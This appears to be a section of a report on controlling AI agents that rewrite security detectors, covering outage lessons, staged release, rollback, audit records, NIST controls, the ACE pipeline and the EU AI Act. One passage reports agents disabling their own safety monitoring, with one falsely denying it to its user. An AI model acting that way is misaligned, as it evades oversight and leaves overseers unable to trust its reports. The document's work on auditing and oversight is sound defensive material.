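The same bad file caused a much less obvious failure in an older version of the routing software than in the newer one. Customers on the older version saw no errors, but their classifier gave every request a score of zero, so those with rules to block bots began blocking real visitors.

An automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors. But engineers suspected an attack, partly because good and bad files alternated at first and the service kept recovering. They didn't focus on restoring an old file until two hours later. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the outage began. An automatic rollback to the last working file could have started before anyone found the cause.

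A second outage, on 5 December 2025, affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2026) traces both outages to configuration changes that reached the whole network within seconds, whereas new software had to pass checks at several stages before it reached all customers. Cloudflare made the December change in a hurry to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. People are most tempted to skip stages when an attack is under way, so the release process needs a faster route for urgent changes that still releases them in stages.

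### Tests, stages and rollback for a detector

Both companies had sound controls for software, but they treated detection content as data and released it through a separate, faster process. An agent that revises detectors mostly uses that faster process, since it edits rules, thresholds, feature lists and exclusions. A change to any of these can do as much damage as a change to the program that reads them.

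The first control is an independent test. It should run the finished detector in the software that will run it in production, on inputs the agent didn't choose and with an evaluator the agent can't edit. It should also include values that the usual test data leave out. CrowdStrike's tests now do this by trying a specific value in every field.

The second control is staged release. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed, which would still have been a serious incident. A first stage of 0.01% would have cut the number to about 850. The sensor crashed the next time Windows sent it a message of the relevant type, and Cloudflare's test raised an alarm within minutes, so a first stage of ten or fifteen minutes would probably have caught both faults. An urgent detection rule could therefore pass through several stages in an hour or two.

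The third control is automatic rollback. The team decides in advance which signs, such as a crash or a sudden doubling of alerts, will trigger a return to the old version. The rollback has to restore everything that version used, including the model file, the threshold and the exclusions, because last week's script with this week's feature list is an untested combination.

These controls work best against obvious failures. Suppose an edit lowers a detector's recall from 70% to 50%, and the team first runs the new version on 1% of a network that has 100 malicious flows a day. The lower recall would not cause a crash or a flood of alerts that could trigger a rollback. With about one malicious flow a day in the first stage, the new version would catch about 15 in a month where the old one would have caught 21, and that difference could easily be chance.

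Keeping the old detector running alongside the new one would let the team continue comparing the two versions' alerts on live traffic. The release software can also replay saved attacks at each stage and restore the old version if the new one misses an attack it should catch.

A team also has to decide what happens when a detector can't load its new files. Cloudflare now falls back on the last working configuration, a policy it calls "fail stale". For most detectors, running the previous working version is safer than running none. If there is no such configuration, Cloudflare's bot classifier lets traffic through without a proper check. That makes sense for a company whose customers mainly want their websites to stay up, but an attacker who found a way to break the classifier could also get past it.

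Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before its systems detected it. This is plausible because the new process starts with a small share of traffic and monitors for errors.

### Why an agent's own account isn't enough

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents then falsely told its user it had not done so. OpenAI thinks this may be a harmless kind of over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation yet.

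A team can't use an agent's summary as the audit trail. An audit trail is a record that lets an outsider reconstruct who or what changed a detector, on what evidence, and who approved the change. Even an honest agent can get its history wrong, especially after a long session or a restart. The software that runs the revision loop should therefore write the record as events happen and store it where the agent can't edit or delete it. The record can also include the agent's summary, labelled as the agent's description.

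### A sample entry for one changed detector

The entry below is invented and reuses the earlier example of a million flows a day with 100 attacks. The old detector is the one with 70% recall and a 0.01% false-positive rate. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Network classifier script, version 14 to version 15. The detection team's lead requested it because of missed web attacks. |
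| Agent | Exact model version; full text and hashes of the standing instructions and the task prompt; the tools and files available to the agent |
| Data | Training: up to 31 October. Validation: 1 to 14 November, 1,400 attacks. Held-out test: 15 to 21 November, 700 attacks. One hash per file. |
| Evaluator | Version 6, with its hash; ran outside the agent's workspace |
| Attempts | 41 in total: 6 crashed, 34 scored lower, 1 went forward. Code, output and score saved for each. |
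| Validation result | Recall 80% |
| Test result (one use) | Recall 77%, or 539 of 700 attacks (version 14: 490). False alarms: 630 (version 14: 700). |
| Code differences | 38 lines changed, two new features, one new exclusion for the backup server that expires on 1 March 2027 |
| Alert differences on the test data | Gained: 61 attacks and 40 false alarms. Lost: 12 attacks and 110 false alarms. |
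| Approver | A named engineer who didn't request the change. Opened the evidence at 10:05 on 24 November and approved at 10:50. Note: "Another rule still catches the 12 lost attacks." |
| Release | 1% of sensors for one hour, 10% for a day, then all |
| Rollback point | Version 14 with its model file, threshold and exclusions; a trial restore worked on 23 November. Triggers: a crash, twice the usual alerts, or a miss on a saved attack. |

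Without the number of attempts, an outsider couldn't tell whether the 80% came from one try or the luckiest of 41. Here the held-out result is three points lower, which is the selection gap, but the detector still improves on version 14. The new version catches 49 more attacks overall but misses 12 that the old one caught, a loss that appears in the alert differences but not in the recall figures. Someone investigating a breach six months later could check whether the attack resembled those 12.

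An outsider can also repeat the test by running the saved script on the saved data with the saved evaluator. This should again produce 539 caught attacks and 630 false alarms, provided that the script makes no random choices or the record includes the random seed. Repeating the agent's work is much less reliable, because the same model will often write a different script from the same prompt, and its provider may have withdrawn the model by then. The record therefore has to contain the prompt and the scripts from all 41 attempts, which cost almost nothing to store.

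The times in the approver's field are there for a reason. In Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, a system for investigating suspicious logins has an audit log of the network's state, the chosen action, the time and the version of the decision policy. It also requires a person to approve any change to the infrastructure. Yet the whole cycle, from detection to human approval, took a median of 6.3 seconds. Nobody can weigh much evidence in that time. A log that only contained the word "approved" would make a six-second click look the same as a 45-minute review. (A long interval doesn't prove that someone read carefully, of course.)

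A hash shows that a file is the same one the agent used, but not that its labels were right. If analysts had wrongly closed 50 attacks as harmless, the record would preserve the mistake, but it would also let the team find every detector that had used those labels.

Software can fill in most of these fields. People mainly have to explain why they want the change and why they approved it. A full record may also include personal information, since a prompt can contain the text of someone's email. A team might store this material separately, with stricter access, and put only its hash in the main record.

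### What NIST's catalogue requires

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of safeguards called SP 800-53. Federal agencies have to select controls from it for their systems, and many companies use it voluntarily. The fifth revision of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* never mentions an agent that rewrites detectors in the controls below, but they fit the case fairly well:

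| Control | Requirement | Use for a changed detector |
|---|---|---|
| CM-3 | Review controlled changes, approve or reject them, and keep records | A named approver and a saved decision |
| CM-3(2) | Test changes before finishing their implementation | A held-out test and a replay of saved attacks |
| CM-4(1) | Analyse changes in a separate test environment | A trial run away from live traffic |
| CM-5(4) | Require two qualified people to approve and implement a change | Exclusions and other edits that reduce detection |
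| CM-2(3) | Keep earlier configurations for rollback | The whole of version 14 |
| AU-3 | Record what happened, when, where, its source, its outcome and who or what was involved | The basic facts of each attempt and release |
| AU-9 | Protect audit records from unauthorised access, changes and deletion | A log that the agent can't alter |
| AU-10 | Keep irrefutable evidence of who performed chosen actions | A signed approval |

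The controls with a number in brackets are enhancements, which apply only to some systems. AU-10 covers a "process acting on behalf of an individual", which describes an agent well. This implies that the record should identify both the agent and the person it was working for. Giving each agent its own account would make this much easier than letting it use an engineer's login.

For especially important logs, the catalogue's enhancements to AU-9 include storing records on a physically separate system, writing them to media that can't be overwritten, and requiring two people to approve a deletion. According to the catalogue, someone with privileged access to a system may interfere with an audit of their own actions. An agent with permission to change both a detector and its log would create the same risk.

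An organisation could satisfy the wording of some of these controls with very poor records. A log entry that reads "24 November, 11:00, detection server, detector-agent account, script updated, success" contains all six items in AU-3, but it omits how many candidates the agent tried and which data it used. An enhancement, AU-3(1), lets an organisation add fields, and the earlier sample entry could serve as the list of what to add.

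CM-3 also has a significant gap, because it lets each organisation decide which types of changes to control. A company could apply CM-3 to its software and leave out the data files that contain its detection rules. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had a similar arrangement before their outages, although neither company's account discusses CM-3. A team that uses an agent should list rules, thresholds, exclusions, feature files and test labels as controlled items.

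FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing cloud services, also includes CM-3 in its Class C and Class D baselines, according to FedRAMP's *Configuration Management*.

NIST is also preparing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI system. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, last updated in October 2026, still lists overlays for single agents and groups of agents among the proposed use cases. The project was called COSAiS until an executive order required US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". An outline from January 2026 covers predictive AI, which would include many classifiers but not the agent that revises them. For now, teams have to adapt the general controls themselves.

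### ACE: compliance records without approval

One system already connects detection rules to the NIST catalogue. Ceesay, Sahay and colleagues (2026), in *ACE*, describe a pipeline that begins with an alert from Suricata:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1, describes the suspected attack in words.
2. Software finds the three NIST controls whose text is most similar to the description.
3. The language model scores how relevant each control is.
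4. Ordinary code takes details such as a web address or a program name from the original alert and inserts them into a fixed rule template.
5. The code installs the new rule on the machine that runs Suricata, and a registry records which alerts ACE has processed and which rules it has written.

The language model never writes a rule itself, which prevents syntax errors and keeps a mistaken description of an attack out of the rule. In a small laboratory test with eight attacks, ACE wrote six rules from three of the alerts and installed all six. The other five alerts lacked suitable details. The full run took about three minutes.

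Ceesay and colleagues report 100% detection, but this mostly reflects Suricata's existing rules, because ACE starts only after an alert. They confirmed that the new rules appeared in Suricata's rule file but didn't report whether those rules caught anything the old ones would have missed. Three tests with harmless traffic raised no new alerts, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 63% for such traffic.

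ACE's compliance records match attacks to NIST controls, but the average relevance score of 0.87 came from the language model, and no expert checked the matches. More importantly, an auditor would also want to know whether the rule change itself followed the controls for changes. In this test it didn't, because ACE installed rules with no human approval, and Ceesay and colleagues leave rollback for future work. A company could therefore have a list of NIST controls attached to a change that CM-3 would not allow.

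ACE's registry is still a useful start because it only adds entries and links each rule to the alert that prompted it. Unlike the sample entry, its entries lack an approver, evidence from a held-out test and a rollback point. The registry is also on the same machine as the pipeline, so an agent with wider permissions than ACE's language model might be able to alter it. Ceesay and colleagues suggest having a human approve rules before they are installed, which would be a small change to the design.

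### Does the EU's AI Act apply?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its detailed requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace dangerous situations and substantial modifications. Providers and users must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

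Most detectors probably fall outside the high-risk class. The closest category covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. But under Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory text, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals are not themselves binding, but courts use them to interpret the law. A script that only looks for intruders in a power company's network would therefore probably not be high-risk under this category.

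Because the exception uses the word "solely", it might not cover a system that detects intruders and also decides when to shut down a turbine. Another high-risk category includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A tool that scores employees to find possible insider threats could fall into that category even if a security team runs it. The classification depends on the product's intended use, so calling it a security tool doesn't settle the question.

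The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act that took effect in July 2026, gives companies whose detectors qualify as high-risk more time to comply. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure and employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery.

Even then, the Act's minimum wouldn't be enough for a changed detector. Article 12 mainly covers events while a system is in use, and six months is short for an exclusion, since many in the Sigma collection have lasted for years. A team should keep the record of a change for as long as any part of the change remains in the detector, and for some time afterwards, because companies can discover breaches late.

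National cyber agencies recommend some of the same controls, whether or not a system is high-risk. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published *AI Data Security*, which recommends tracking where data came from and using hashes and digital signatures to reveal changes. In December 2025, agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a guide for industrial systems. It recommends keeping people responsible for important decisions and planning for AI to fail without disrupting operations. The first guide supports the data hashes in the sample entry, and the second supports a named approver and a tested rollback, though neither is mainly about agents that rewrite detectors.
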